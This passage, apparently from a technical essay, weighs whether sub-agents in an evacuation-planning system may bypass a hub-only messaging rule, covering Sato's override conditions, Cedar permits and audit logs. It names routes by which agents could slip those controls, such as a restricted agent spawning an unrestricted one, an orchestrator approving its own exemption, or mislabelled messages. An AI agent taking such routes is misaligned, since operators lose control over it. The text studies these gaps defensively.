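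This is closer to an enforcer's check than any of the built-in settings, but it can let messages through when it fails, as it does if the operator forgets to make the script executable on macOS or Linux. Claude Code also skips hooks in a project's agent files until someone trusts the folder, but still runs the agent. The evacuation should use an unattended session, because in an interactive one Claude might launch the district agents as teammates, and Anthropic does not list hooks among the parts of an agent's definition that teammates keep. The operator should test the setup by having District 2's agent try to message District 4.

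OpenClaw has a built-in permission for named agents, but it covers tools rather than messages. Suppose an intake agent isn't allowed to edit files but needs to hand work to a coding agent that is. The operator can name the coding agent in the `delegateToolsTo` setting, which lifts the intake agent's own restrictions for that handoff but leaves wider restrictions in place. The coding agent can't transfer the grant to a third agent, and if OpenClaw can't apply the grant safely, it doesn't create the sub-agent. A permission for direct messages could work similarly.

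The operator sets `delegateToolsTo` in the configuration, and the model cannot supply it as an argument when it creates a sub-agent. In the other products, a person or a developer's program has to turn on the relevant feature, but the model may then have a lot of freedom. For example, an OpenAI agent chooses whom to message. Claude's choice of names affects which siblings can reach each other, and with agent teams on, it can turn an ordinary delegation into a team.

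A switch meant for people still needs protection from project files and agents. A Claude Code project can have its own settings file, which overrides a user's personal settings, so opening a project could turn on agent teams for someone who had turned them off. An agent with permission to edit that file might be able to do the same, and Claude Code rereads the setting each time Claude creates a sub-agent. An organisation can keep teams off by setting the variable to `0` in its managed settings, which Claude Code applies after every other source.

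## When direct messages are worth the risk

Sato's delegation draft sets formal conditions for an override, covering the spawn record, the policies and the log, but doesn't specify what would justify one. An operator who met every condition could open a channel between Districts 2 and 3 for no purpose, and the enforcer would accept it.

Speed is the only reason Sato records for allowing direct messages. Open issue OQ-SPAWN-06 raises a "potential need" for a bounded direct channel where delay matters. The channel would carry only the kinds of content that the plan already passes between dependent parts of a task. Sato gives the issue medium priority and leaves it for a later document.

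Such a channel wouldn't help with the bridge, because the plan lists no dependency between Districts 2 and 3. It would only speed up exchanges that somebody had foreseen. An operator needs a broader way to decide, starting with the drawbacks of relaying messages through the hub.

### What relaying costs

When District 2's agent reports a change of plan, the report waits until the orchestrator finishes any step in progress. The orchestrator reads it, decides who needs it and writes a message to District 3's agent, which reads that message when its own current step ends. A direct message skips the orchestrator but still has to wait for District 3's agent. If that agent is in the middle of a two-minute traffic simulation, a direct channel may save no time.

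Relaying can also lose information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls the orchestrator an "information bottleneck". In its example, several sub-agents review a piece of software. If the security reviewer finds a flaw in how users log in, the sub-agent reviewing the overall design may need to know, and the orchestrator has to recognise this and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, the orchestrator's summaries often lose important details.

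This advice is based on teams that Anthropic has observed, and it includes no measurements. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator and sub-agents for most uses, then changing the design where it works poorly. One common combination uses an orchestrator for the overall task and a shared store for the one part where agents need to collaborate closely.

The orchestrator's attention is limited too. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which four sub-agents were reworking part of a program. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The check returned a sub-agent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. Both transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context and took up some of its attention on every later turn.

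Garg is cautious about generalising from this case. The transcripts were real, but the claim that they used more tokens than the duplicated work of four agents came from the orchestrator, which was judging its own mistake. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and tested the resulting rules only with Claude Sonnet 5. The case is also weak evidence about direct messages, because the orchestrator wasn't relaying anything between siblings. It had asked for far more than it needed, and a short status report would have solved the problem.

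Enough relayed messages can still fill the orchestrator's context. If each update is 300 tokens and the orchestrator writes another 300 to pass it on, 200 updates an hour would add 120,000 tokens an hour to its context unless the software trims it. Direct messages would keep that text out of the orchestrator's context, but it would have less information about what the districts were doing. They might not reduce the total number of tokens either, since Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams, which had both a hub and sibling messages, took more turns than their centralised teams.

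### How busy is the hub?

An operator can estimate whether the orchestrator is a bottleneck from two numbers: how many updates it relays in an hour, λ, and how many seconds each one takes, *s*. The share of its time that relaying uses is

*U* = λ*s* / 3,600

If the orchestrator takes 8 seconds to relay each update, 200 updates an hour take 1,600 seconds, or 44% of its time. At 600 an hour, they would take 4,800 seconds, but an hour has only 3,600. The orchestrator can relay 450, so the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After one hour, a new update would wait 20 minutes before the orchestrator reaches it.

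Delays become serious before the orchestrator reaches its limit. If updates arrive at random and each takes the same time, the average wait before the orchestrator starts on one is *sU* / (2(1 − *U*)), a standard result from queueing theory:

| Updates per hour | Time needed | Share of the hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 s | 44% | 3 s |
| 400 | 3,200 s | 89% | 32 s |
| 440 | 3,520 s | 98% | 176 s |
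| 600 | 4,800 s | 133% | Keeps growing |

These figures assume that the orchestrator only relays messages. If planning takes up half its time, even 200 updates an hour keep it busy 94% of the time. Updates can also come in bursts during emergencies. If an aftershock causes each of the five districts to send 10 updates at once, the orchestrator needs 400 seconds to relay them all, so the last one arrives nearly seven minutes late.

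Opening one direct channel may not be enough to fix an overloaded hub. At 600 updates an hour, the operator has to divert at least 150 from the orchestrator to stop the backlog from growing. If 250 of the 600 updates pass between Districts 2 and 3, a direct channel between them would cut the orchestrator's load to 350 updates an hour, or 78% of its capacity. If only 50 do, the orchestrator would still be overloaded, at 122% of capacity, despite the added risk.

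Reducing the traffic is worth trying first. If five agents together send 600 updates an hour, each sends one every 30 seconds, and many of those may report no change. The orchestrator could also read updates in batches. If it can handle ten in one 20-second turn, 600 an hour would take a third of its time. But updates arrive every 6 seconds on average, so a batch of ten takes about a minute to fill, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

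The operator should also find out what the orchestrator does during the 8 seconds. If it only copies text, a direct channel loses little. If it checks the report against a traffic sensor, a direct channel saves time by skipping that check, which is probably the most valuable thing the orchestrator does.

### Do agents work better when they can talk freely?

Direct messages might let agents correct each other's mistakes as well as communicate faster. Two experiments from 2026 provide evidence about error correction, but neither measured how long messages took to arrive.

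*BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let specialist agents write to each other by name. One could search the web, another analyse images and a third run code. They could discuss a point, challenge a result, offer guidance or ask for an explanation. A "Chair" agent with no tools started the work and wrote the final answer. The system stored every message, and the Chair could read them all whenever another agent wrote to it, so this was closer to a logged direct channel than to private conversation.

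BusMA answered more questions correctly on average than four existing systems that send messages through a manager or router. The test used 200 questions from each of 12 datasets, covering images, mathematics and general knowledge. With DeepSeek-V3, BusMA averaged 68.6% and the best of the other systems averaged 63.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 76.3% and 73.8%. On GAIA, a harder set of 165 questions that require browsing and reading files, BusMA scored 48.5%, and the better of two specialised systems scored 44.2%.

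Those systems differed in many ways besides who could talk to whom. A more useful test replaced the Chair with a manager and stopped the specialists from messaging each other:

| Dataset | Specialists can message each other | Manager only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | 76.0% | 71.5% | 4.5 points |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 79.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 points |
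| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.5% | 68.0% | 1.5 points |

This is weak evidence for direct messages. On GPQA, 1.5 points is only three questions. Even the 7-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. The coordinator's instructions also differed. The Chair was invited to reason and consult others, while the manager was told to divide up the task and avoid doing detailed work itself. Some or all of the difference could come from that change.

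In the paper's longest example, the Chair and the code agent spend 13 steps discussing a probability problem about regular polygons, with no messages between siblings. The Chair asks for an explanation, and the code agent replaces a wrong formula with the right one. A hub-only system could do the same, since the rule lets an orchestrator question its sub-agents any number of times. The discussion then goes on too long, and the agents wrongly decide that a triangle's centre is not inside it. They conclude that the formula fails for a triangle and add this false exception to a correct answer.

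BusMA also can't show whether direct messages reduce the load on a busy hub, because Peng and colleagues ran only one agent at a time, to match the other systems, and most tasks needed just two or three agents.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, controlled the comparison more tightly. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no prediction markets that closed after its training data ended. The model and tools stayed the same throughout, with web search turned off, and only the way the agents worked together changed:

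- **Pipeline:** a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in that order.
- **Independent:** three agents forecast alone, and the system averages their answers.
- **Orchestrator:** a planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers.
- **Debate:** three agents read and criticise each other's forecasts for two rounds.
- **Consensus:** three agents revise their forecasts until they nearly agree, for up to three rounds.

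The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better, and the market prices scored 0.152.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per market | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
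| Consensus | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

Debate and consensus, in which agents revised their forecasts after seeing each other's, scored worst. Asked whether oil would hit $100, the first three arrangements gave probabilities of 55% to 85%, while debate gave 12% and consensus 15%. Oil did hit $100. However, no difference between two arrangements was statistically significant, even before the researchers corrected for ten comparisons. They estimate that confirming the gaps between consensus and the others would take roughly 400 to 500 markets, and that most of the remaining gaps would take between 1,100 and 2,500.

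The orchestrator doesn't come out well here either, since it cost three times as much as independent agents and scored no better.

These experiments' results may differ because their agents had different things to share. The forecasting agents shared one model and one set of tools, so they mostly had opinions to exchange. BusMA's specialists had different tools, so one could supply a fact or run a check that another couldn't. If so, a channel for sharing facts that only one agent has, such as District 2's new departure time, would be more useful than one for debating the best route. This explanation is plausible, but both studies were small and neither tested it.

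Even a report that seems useful can be wrong. In one BusMA failure, the web agent confidently reported the wrong symmetry for a molecule. The Chair had no search tool to check the claim, and accepted it. District 3's agent would be in the same position if it received a road report it couldn't verify.

### Alternatives to try first

Several changes could get the right information to District 3 without a direct channel.

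Once the orchestrator has information about the bridge, it can **declare the dependency** by revising the plan so that District 3's routes depend on District 2's. The system then automatically passes District 2's finished routes to District 3's agent. This is slower because the two agents no longer work in parallel. If each needs six minutes, the routes take twelve. This approach also works better for final results than for plans that keep changing.

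If summaries lose details, the orchestrator can pass a reference to a stored result instead of rewriting it. District 3's agent then opens District 2's actual route plan. A companion draft, *The Data Artifact Management (DAM) Protocol for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), would label each stored item with its source, who may use it and when it expires. The expiry time matters here because a route plan made before an aftershock could be worse than none.

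In Sato's delegation draft, District 3's agent would need a recorded grant to read its sibling's protected plan. The grant is also an exception, but a smaller one than a message channel, because it lets one agent read one record and doesn't let District 2's agent interrupt District 3's.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor used references with a large team of agents. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, agents recorded their decisions in shared design documents, and the code linked back to them. Letting planning agents know about each other hadn't solved their conflicts, which became harder to manage as the agents blocked one another with competing edits.

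The operator could also **merge the two tasks** and have one agent plan routes for both District 2 and District 3. This would remove the need for messages about the bridge. Two of Garg's four sub-agents were working on the same area of the program, and each had to learn it from scratch. Garg concluded that one agent should usually handle tasks that require the same understanding. Anthropic similarly advises dividing work by the information each agent needs, not by the type of work.

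A merged agent has more to keep track of, and its mistakes affect both districts. In Sato's design, each mandate covers a single governed object, so the agent would also need separate mandates for the two route plans. The policy that protects siblings' objects could then stop it from reading one district's plan while acting under the other's mandate.

Finally, the enforcer could forward messages without waiting for the orchestrator's model to read them. District 2's agent would fill in a short form giving the road, the time and the number of buses. The enforcer would check the form, log it, deliver it to District 3's agent and copy the orchestrator. Sato already requires something similar for warnings. When a monitoring agent reports a probable problem, the enforcer must alert the agents working on related objects, and those agents must not contact each other directly.

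Extending this to ordinary updates would remove the 8-second relay and keep a record of the content. It would not check whether a message was true, and it might also need an override if Sato's rule is read strictly. But it would give the operator more control than an open channel, and it is probably the best substitute when speed is the only problem.

### A test for operators

The test below draws together the evidence and arguments so far and is not a published standard. An operator should allow a direct channel only if it meets all five conditions.

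1. **Measured need:** Logs show that relayed messages arrive too late to be useful, or that the hub is overloaded and this pair causes enough of the traffic to matter. A general feeling that the hub is slow isn't enough.
2. **Narrow content:** The channel carries a few specified facts, preferably in fixed fields. Free text leaves room for planted instructions, side deals and long debates. A limit on the number of messages also helps, because Anthropic warns that agents with a shared store can keep responding to each other without making progress.
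3. **Reversible effects:** If a message is false, the recipient can undo what it did before anyone comes to harm. The operator can require the orchestrator's confirmation for anything else.
4. **Trusted inputs:** The sender bases its messages on sources that an attacker can't easily write to. Otherwise, the channel gives hostile text a route around the hub.
5. **No adequate alternative:** The operator has tried or ruled out the simpler changes, including sending fewer updates.

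The need and the lack of alternatives show that the channel would help. The other three conditions limit the damage if it goes wrong, so a more urgent need shouldn't excuse a failure to meet them. This standard is stricter than the earlier model of how errors spread would suggest, because adding one link made little difference in that model. But the model only counted how many agents adopted an error and didn't include what they did as a result.

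Direct messages are worth the risk in the following case. An aftershock closes the other crossing, and Districts 2 and 3 must share the bridge for three hours. District 2's agent keeps changing its departure times. District 3's agent can hold its buses at the last junction, but only if it receives notice of a change within 30 seconds. The orchestrator is receiving 600 updates an hour, 250 of them between these two districts, and is several minutes behind.

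The channel carries only a convoy number and a new crossing time. District 2's agent sets these times using the agency's own dispatch system and road sensors, and reads nothing from the public. After a message, District 3's agent may hold buses for up to five minutes and can release them at any point. The orchestrator gets a copy of each change to read later.

The agency has considered the alternatives to a direct channel. Batching is too slow, and a declared dependency would make District 3 wait for a plan that is never final. One agent can't handle both districts' buses quickly enough. A shared list of crossing times would almost work, but District 3's agent would have to check it every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. The agency's software also can't forward messages without the orchestrator. If it could, the agency should use forwarding instead of a direct channel.

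Suppose District 4's agent reads social media posts about damaged roads and could tell District 5's agent directly when a road to the hospital is blocked, so that ambulances can take another route. Direct messages are not worth the risk here, because anyone can write a false post, and sending an ambulance on a longer route may do irreversible harm. This is true even though minutes matter to the patients and the message could be as short as a road name.

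The agency should send these reports through the orchestrator, which should handle them before routine updates. If no other urgent report is waiting, the delay would be at most 16 seconds, with up to 8 for the orchestrator to finish its current task and 8 to relay the report. The orchestrator could also take slightly longer to check a traffic camera before any ambulance turns around.

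## How an override is declared and validated

An operator who decides that two sub-agents should talk directly still has to get the enforcer to allow it. In Sato's delegation draft, a sub-agent may be exempt from the hub-only rule only if four conditions hold:

1. The sub-agent's spawn record has `hub_only` set to `false`.
2. The agent that created it is also exempt from the rule, or is the cluster coordinator.
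3. The active policies contain an explicit permit for direct messages, limited to one pair of sub-agents and one type of content.
4. The audit record contains an event called `DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` before the first direct message goes out.

Together, these conditions keep exceptions narrow, but Sato doesn't say who may approve them. Read literally, the draft also requires the enforcer to check the permit and the event before the agents named in them exist.

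### What each condition blocks

Changing the setting in the spawn record to `false` stops the enforcer from automatically refusing the agent's direct messages, whoever the recipient is. If District 2's agent needs to reach only District 3, for example, only the policies would then stop it from writing to Districts 1, 4 and 5. The orchestrator proposes the value when it requests a new sub-agent, and the enforcer signs the record.

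Sato describes no way to change the record after that. Suppose an aftershock closes the other crossing at 7:30, when District 2's agent is already running as hub-only. The agency can't switch the setting. Stopping and resuming the agent wouldn't help either, because the mandate for resuming work may not exceed the original. The orchestrator would have to create a new agent for District 2 and hand over the work.

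An agency that expects to need a channel could start both agents with `false` and add the permit only when needed. This is quicker in an emergency, but until then both agents run without the automatic refusal.

The condition on the creator stops a restricted agent from escaping the rule by creating an unrestricted sub-agent. Whoever set the creator's limits has control. That is the orchestrator for the simulation agents, and for the district agents it is the operator, who configures the top orchestrator.

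This condition does little to restrain the top orchestrator. The orchestrator is probably the cluster coordinator, although Sato's glossary doesn't define that role. A coordinator meets the condition even if its own record says hub-only. The role can also pass to another agent session partway through a task. Sato marks such a change as requiring notice to a human, but not approval.

An exemption can also extend to an agent's sub-agents. Once District 2's agent has `false` in its record, it counts as an exempt creator, so its simulation agents may have `false` too, though they would still need their own permits. The simplest precaution is to stop any agent with a direct channel from creating sub-agents.

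The permit sets most of the override's limits. It can let District 2's agent tell District 3's agent about road closures without allowing messages to District 4 or messages to District 3 about anything else. However, Cedar doesn't check whether a permit is narrow. A permit that lets every agent message every other agent would also match a request from District 2 to District 3.

The enforcer therefore has to check the permit as well as the request. Cedar reports which policies decided a request, so the enforcer could refuse a message unless a suitably narrow permit was among them. It could also reject broad permits for direct messages when someone tries to load them.

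Sato doesn't name anyone who must approve the permit. Presumably the operator does, because Sato refers elsewhere to "operator Cedar policy" and forbids operators to remove a baseline policy, which implies that they can edit the others. The omission is still surprising, since Sato names a decision-maker for several less important matters, such as transfers of computing budget, which the cluster coordinator approves.

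The override rules don't explicitly stop the orchestrator from adding the permit either. An operator should make sure that no agent can edit the policies. Otherwise, the orchestrator could propose an exemption and then approve it.

The last condition prevents a channel from opening without a record. The enforcer writes and signs the event, so neither agent controls it. But Cedar can't confirm that the event exists, because a request to send a direct message includes the two session numbers and the content type but nothing about the log. A request to open a sibling's protected object does include a value confirming that the log contains the grant. An implementer could add a similar value to message requests, or have the enforcer search the log.

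Even when all four conditions are met, the orchestrator can't grant District 2's agent `DirectSubAgentComm`, the action of sending a direct message, if the operator has left it out of the orchestrator's mandate.

### A channel for road closures

Suppose the agency decides that Districts 2 and 3 may send each other road-closure updates. Each update contains only a road, its status and a time, and comes from the agency's own sensors. The three examples below are invented. They use Sato's names for fields and actions, but Sato provides no permit of this kind.

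The spawn record for District 2's agent, shortened, might look like this:

```json
{
  "sacr_id": "spawn-record-d2",
  "parent_session_id": "session-orchestrator",
  "hub_only": false,
  "can_decompose": false,
  "max_spawn_depth": 0,
  "replan_authority": "BOUNDED",
  "scope_constraints": {
    "tool_subset": ["road_map", "traffic_model", "send_message"],
    "cedar_action_subset": ["ReadSovereignObject",
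                            "WriteSovereignObject",
                            "DirectSubAgentComm"]
  }
}
```

District 3's agent needs a similar record, because it will also send updates. Neither agent can create sub-agents, so the exemption can't spread.

The `replan_authority` setting is easy to overlook. Under the default, `NONE`, District 3's agent would have no authority to reroute its buses even if it learned that the bridge was closed. `BOUNDED` lets it reroute them within the agency's limits if it reports the change through Sato's procedure for escalating to humans.

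The permit covers both directions:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"DirectSubAgentComm",
  resource
)
when {
  context.comm_content_type == "road-closure" &&
  (
    (context.initiating_session_id == "session-d2" &&
     context.target_session_id == "session-d3") ||
    (context.initiating_session_id == "session-d3" &&
     context.target_session_id == "session-d2")
  )
};
```

If the agency wanted only District 2 to send updates, it would delete the second pair of session numbers. It could also add a forbid for direct messages with the same conditions in its "unless" clause. A broad permit added later would then have no effect. This would restore much of the protection the agents lost when their records changed to `false`. As with Sato's policy on protected objects, this works only if the enforcer supplies every value each time.

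Sato writes the action's name both with and without the prefix `SOOS::`. Cedar treats these as different actions, so a permit or forbid with the wrong form would never match, and the forbid would block nothing. The implementer has to choose one form and use it throughout.

Sato doesn't say who sets the content type. If the sender does, District 2's agent could label any text as a road closure, including an offer to swap evacuees. The enforcer should instead set the label itself and accept only messages that fit a fixed form.

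Before the first message from District 2 to District 3, the enforcer adds this event to the audit record:

```json
{
  "event_type": "DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED",
  "initiating_session_id": "session-d2",
  "receiving_session_id": "session-d3",
  "cedar_permit_ref": "permit-road-closure-d2-d3",
  "authorized_comm_types": ["road-closure"],
  "authorized_at": "2026-08-17T07:40:11Z",
  "gec_signature": "..."
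}
```

The event names one sender and one receiver. Sato doesn't say whether it also covers replies, so it's safer to log a second event before District 3's agent sends its first update.

At 7:40, District 2's agent reports that the bridge has closed. The enforcer finds `false` in the agent's spawn record, so it does not refuse the message outright. It confirms that the agent's mandate includes direct messages and that the text fits the form. Cedar finds the matching permit, the enforcer logs the event, and District 3's agent receives the update.

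### Four requests that test the conditions

Small changes to this example show which conditions the draft makes clear and which it leaves to the implementer.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hub-only district agent that isn't the coordinator asks for an unrestricted simulation agent | The enforcer refuses to create it and returns `HUB_OVERRIDE_NOT_PERMITTED` | The creator is neither exempt nor the coordinator |
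| District 2's agent sends District 3 its shelter numbers | The enforcer refuses the message | The permit covers only road closures |
| District 2's agent sends a road closure, but the audit record has no event | The enforcer must not deliver the message until it has logged the event | The event must come before the first message |
| District 2's agent is unrestricted, but District 3's agent is still hub-only | Unclear | Sato clearly restricts hub-only senders, but not hub-only receivers |

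Sato names no error for the second and third cases. The existing error, `HUB_ONLY_VIOLATION`, is for hub-only senders, so using it here would mislead an investigator. An implementer should add separate errors for a missing permit and a missing event.

It is unclear whether a hub-only agent must be exempt to receive direct messages over a one-way channel. Sato's detailed rules only stop a hub-only agent from *sending* them, which suggests that District 3's agent could receive an update without being exempt. But according to the glossary, hub-only mode prohibits direct communication between sub-agents, and another passage bars the direct-message action "for sessions with hub_only: true". Both restrictions could also apply to the receiver.

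Allowing a hub-only receiver seems better on the merits. District 3's agent could hear about the bridge without gaining the ability to send messages, whereas making it exempt would remove its automatic refusal for no benefit. But an enforcer that guesses wrong could open a channel the operator thought was shut, so it should refuse such messages unless the operator has explicitly allowed them.

### How the coordinator exception became usable

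Version -03 of the draft, which introduced the hub-only rule, contradicted itself about who could create an unrestricted agent. The second condition allowed the cluster coordinator to do so even if the coordinator was hub-only. A separate requirement, HUB-04, prohibited all hub-only agents from doing so, and Sato made no exception for coordinators.

The coordinator exception could therefore never apply. An exempt coordinator already met the condition without it, and if the coordinator was hub-only, HUB-04 required the enforcer to reject the new agent's record. If the evacuation's orchestrator had the default setting, the agency could not have opened a channel between Districts 2 and 3. Version -03 also repeated HUB-04's ban in its list of requirements for implementers, so someone working from that list might never have noticed that an exception was supposed to exist.

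In version -04, Sato rewrote HUB-04 to allow a hub-only creator when all four conditions hold, including the coordinator's exception. The list of requirements now points to the full rule instead of repeating it, so the two can't diverge again. Sato credits a "WIMSE Security Review" with finding the problem. WIMSE is the IETF group that works on identity for software workloads, but the draft doesn't identify the reviewers, so the name is not evidence that the group endorsed the rule.

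The correction missed one passage, which is still in version -05. In a paragraph on sub-agents that create their own sub-agents, Sato says that a hub-only child must not create unrestricted ones, with no exceptions. Suppose District 2's agent is hub-only and coordinates a cluster of its own simulation agents. HUB-04 would allow it to create an unrestricted one if the other conditions held, but this paragraph forbids it.

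No such conflict arises for the top orchestrator, because no other agent created it. An implementer can satisfy both passages by limiting the coordinator exception to the top orchestrator. This also prevents a district agent from gaining the exception by becoming coordinator later.

### Checking the permit too early

The new version of HUB-04 seems to introduce a timing problem. The earlier ban depended only on the creator's setting, which the enforcer can check before it creates an agent. Sato now requires the enforcer to reject the new agent's spawn record unless all four conditions hold, but two of them concern things that normally happen later.

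The permit has to name a specific pair of sub-agents. When the orchestrator requests District 2's agent, neither that agent nor District 3's exists yet. The enforcer gives a new agent its identity only after the checks pass, so the permit can't identify the pair by session number. District 3's agent may not exist yet even after District 2's has been created.

The event requires both session numbers, and the enforcer logs it only when the override "has been validated". If validating the override requires the event, each has to come before the other, and no enforcer could meet HUB-04 exactly as written.

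An enforcer could solve part of the problem by reserving session numbers for both agents in advance, so that the permit could name the pair before either agent existed. But the enforcer would still have to log the override as validated before it had finished validating it.

HUB-04 is mainly about hub-only creators, so it might not apply to an orchestrator that is itself exempt. It is unclear whether this helps, because Sato's general rule on overrides also lists all four conditions as requirements for the exemption in the spawn record.

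Sato may well have intended something more workable than this interpretation. The fourth condition must be met before the first direct message, a deadline that makes little sense if the enforcer must check the condition when creating the agent. Sato probably means the enforcer to check the conditions at different times, but HUB-04 doesn't say so.

A two-stage check would make this explicit.

When the orchestrator creates an agent, the enforcer checks the requested setting, the creator, and whether the operator has authorised an exception by role, such as "the agents for Districts 2 and 3 may exchange road closures". Session numbers are not needed yet. If the authorisation is missing, the enforcer refuses to create an unrestricted agent.

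Once both agents exist, and before it delivers the first direct message, the enforcer matches each role to a session number, using the signed assignments rather than the agents' own claims. It then adds those numbers to the permit, evaluates the message and logs the event. If any step fails, the enforcer does not deliver the message.

Between the two stages, an agent might have `false` in its record but no permit. Cedar would then deny its direct messages by default, unless someone had added a broad permit. The forbid described earlier would block those messages even with a broad permit, if the operator installed it, initially without exceptions, before creating the agents.

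Operators can also use the first stage to screen agents. The enforcer's policy check on new agents can use both the requested hub-only setting and the proposed tools. This constructed policy would stop any agent that reads social media from becoming exempt:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"SpawnSubAgent",
  resource
)
when {
  context.requested_hub_only == false &&
  context.scope_constraints.tool_subset
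    .contains("read_social_media")
};
```

The policy would block an exemption for District 4's agent, which reads public posts about damaged roads, even if the orchestrator asked for one and a permit was already in place. It works only if its list of tools is complete, since an agent with a general web browser could read the same posts.

Cedar's policy templates suit the second stage. An operator can write a template with blanks for the principal and the resource, and software can fill them in later. The blanks can't go in the "when" clause, where the constructed permit puts the session numbers, so to use a template the implementer would need to treat the sender as the principal and the receiver as the resource.

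Sato solves a very similar problem elsewhere in the draft. A mandate normally applies to one existing object, but an agent also needs a mandate to create a new one. Sato therefore defines a creation mandate, which names a *type* of object. The enforcer accepts creation mandates only for creating objects and ordinary mandates only for working on existing ones. An override could likewise use an authorisation that names a role for creating agents and a permit that names a session number for sending messages.

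### A message doesn't open the sender's files

Permission to exchange messages doesn't give District 3's agent access to District 2's route plan, which still needs a separate, recorded grant.

Conversely, an agent with permission to read its sibling's plan still can't send the sibling a message, so an operator can choose the smaller exception. Read access may be enough if District 3's agent needs to see the whole route, but a message is more useful if it needs to know at once that a road has closed.

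Information can still pass between agents when the two permissions are separate. District 2's agent can read its own plan, and the policy on protected objects doesn't stop it from copying the plan into a message. If the plan includes the addresses of evacuees who need medical help, District 3's agent could receive them without opening the protected object. A fixed form with room only for a road, a status and a time would prevent this. This risk is another reason for the enforcer to check a message's content as well as its label.

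### Who may approve an exception, and why

An established security control covers the two points that Sato leaves open. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of controls for protecting information systems, includes AC-3(10), which is about overriding automated access controls. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, which reproduces NIST's text, an organisation must specify the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it, and must audit the override.

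NIST's accompanying guidance gives threats to human life and to an organisation's critical work as examples of situations that might justify an override. The organisation may use the override only in the circumstances it has defined. An evacuation could clearly qualify, but "this is an emergency" would be too vague a condition because it would be true throughout the operation.

The requirement to name roles is fairly recent. An older version of the control, shown in CSF Tools' *AC-3*, required only conditions. The current wording dates from the fifth revision of the catalogue, which NIST published in 2020. That wording appears unchanged since then, because none of the additions and revisions that NIST lists for the August 2025 release in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) are in the access-control family. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, from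 the US government's programme for approving cloud services, still used the August 2025 release in a copy of the catalogue last modified in May 2026.

AC-3(10) is for cases where someone needs to get past an automated refusal. For example, a hospital might let a doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission, then review the decision afterwards. With Sato's override, the operator instead changes the policy in advance, and the enforcer still checks every direct message against it.

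Sato's version is therefore tighter in some ways. It limits the exception to one pair and one type of content, and requires a log entry before the first message. AC-3(10) requires an audit but leaves those details to the organisation. But an enforcer following Sato's draft would accept a narrow, properly logged channel that nobody had a good reason to open, whereas AC-3(10) would require the agency to have stated the reason and decided who could act on it.

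NIST has not yet published guidance on applying these controls to teams of agents. It is developing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, and multi-agent systems are one of five proposed uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, offers a draft outline only for predictive AI. (NIST removed "Securing AI Systems" from the project's name that day to comply with an executive order on terminology.) In the outline, the report on single and multiple agents is last in the planned order of release (NIST, 2026). Applying AC-3(10) to direct messages is therefore an analogy for now, and NIST might choose a different control.

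Even so, an operator can use the analogy to fill the gaps in Sato's conditions. A declaration for the road-closure channel might look like this:

| Item | The agency's declaration |
|---|---|
| Condition for use | Districts 2 and 3 depend on the same crossing, and relayed closures are taking more than 30 seconds to arrive |
| Who may approve it | The duty operations manager |
| Who may not | The orchestrator, or any other agent |
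| Sub-agents | The agents for Districts 2 and 3, in both directions |
| Content | Road, status and time, from the agency's own sensors |
| Access to protected objects | None |

The first three rows come from the questions in AC-3(10), and the rest mostly from Sato's design. The agency could store the declaration with the permit and give both the same reference number. The `DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` event already has a field for the permit's reference, so an investigator could use it to get from the log to the manager's decision.

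The orchestrator can report to the manager that closures are arriving late and ask for a channel. But the orchestrator itself might be overloaded, mistaken or compromised, so the manager should check the delay in the logs before approving the request.

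## How an override is audited and withdrawn

Once Districts 2 and 3 start exchanging road closures, the agency needs to check that they use the channel only for what the manager approved, and close it when they no longer need it. Sato's drafts require the log to show that a channel opened, but don't require it to show what the agents sent through it. Their only withdrawal procedure stops an agent altogether, rather than just closing the channel.

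### What the log must contain

Sato requires the enforcer to log a `SUB_AGENT_COMPOSED` event when it creates a sub-agent. The event contains the spawn record's number, the creator's session and mandate, the new agent's temporary identity, the time and several settings, including `hub_only`. An auditor can therefore list every agent that started out exempt from the hub-only rule.

`DIRECT_COMM_PERMITTED` records both sessions, the permit's reference, the allowed content types and the time. It has no field for who approved the channel, why, or when it should close. The manager's declaration covers the approver and the reason, so the agency should add a closing time there.

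Matching the two events takes an extra step because the creation event doesn't have to include the agent's session number. After the evacuation, an auditor can connect them through a third event, which the enforcer logs when the session closes. This event contains both the session number and the spawn record number.

### How changes to the log show up

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes how the enforcer should store these events. Version -06, from 26 August, makes the log append-only, so software may add entries but no interface may let anyone edit or delete them. Someone with access to the underlying storage could still try, so the design includes several ways to detect tampering.

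The enforcer's signature on each event is the simplest safeguard. If someone adds "shelter numbers" to the allowed types in a stored channel event, the signature no longer matches. But a signature doesn't show whether someone has deleted a whole event.

A chain of hashes helps reveal deleted entries. Each entry stores a hash calculated from the session, the decision, the enforcer's identity, the active policies, the time and the previous hash. Removing an entry from the middle leaves the next one pointing to a missing hash.

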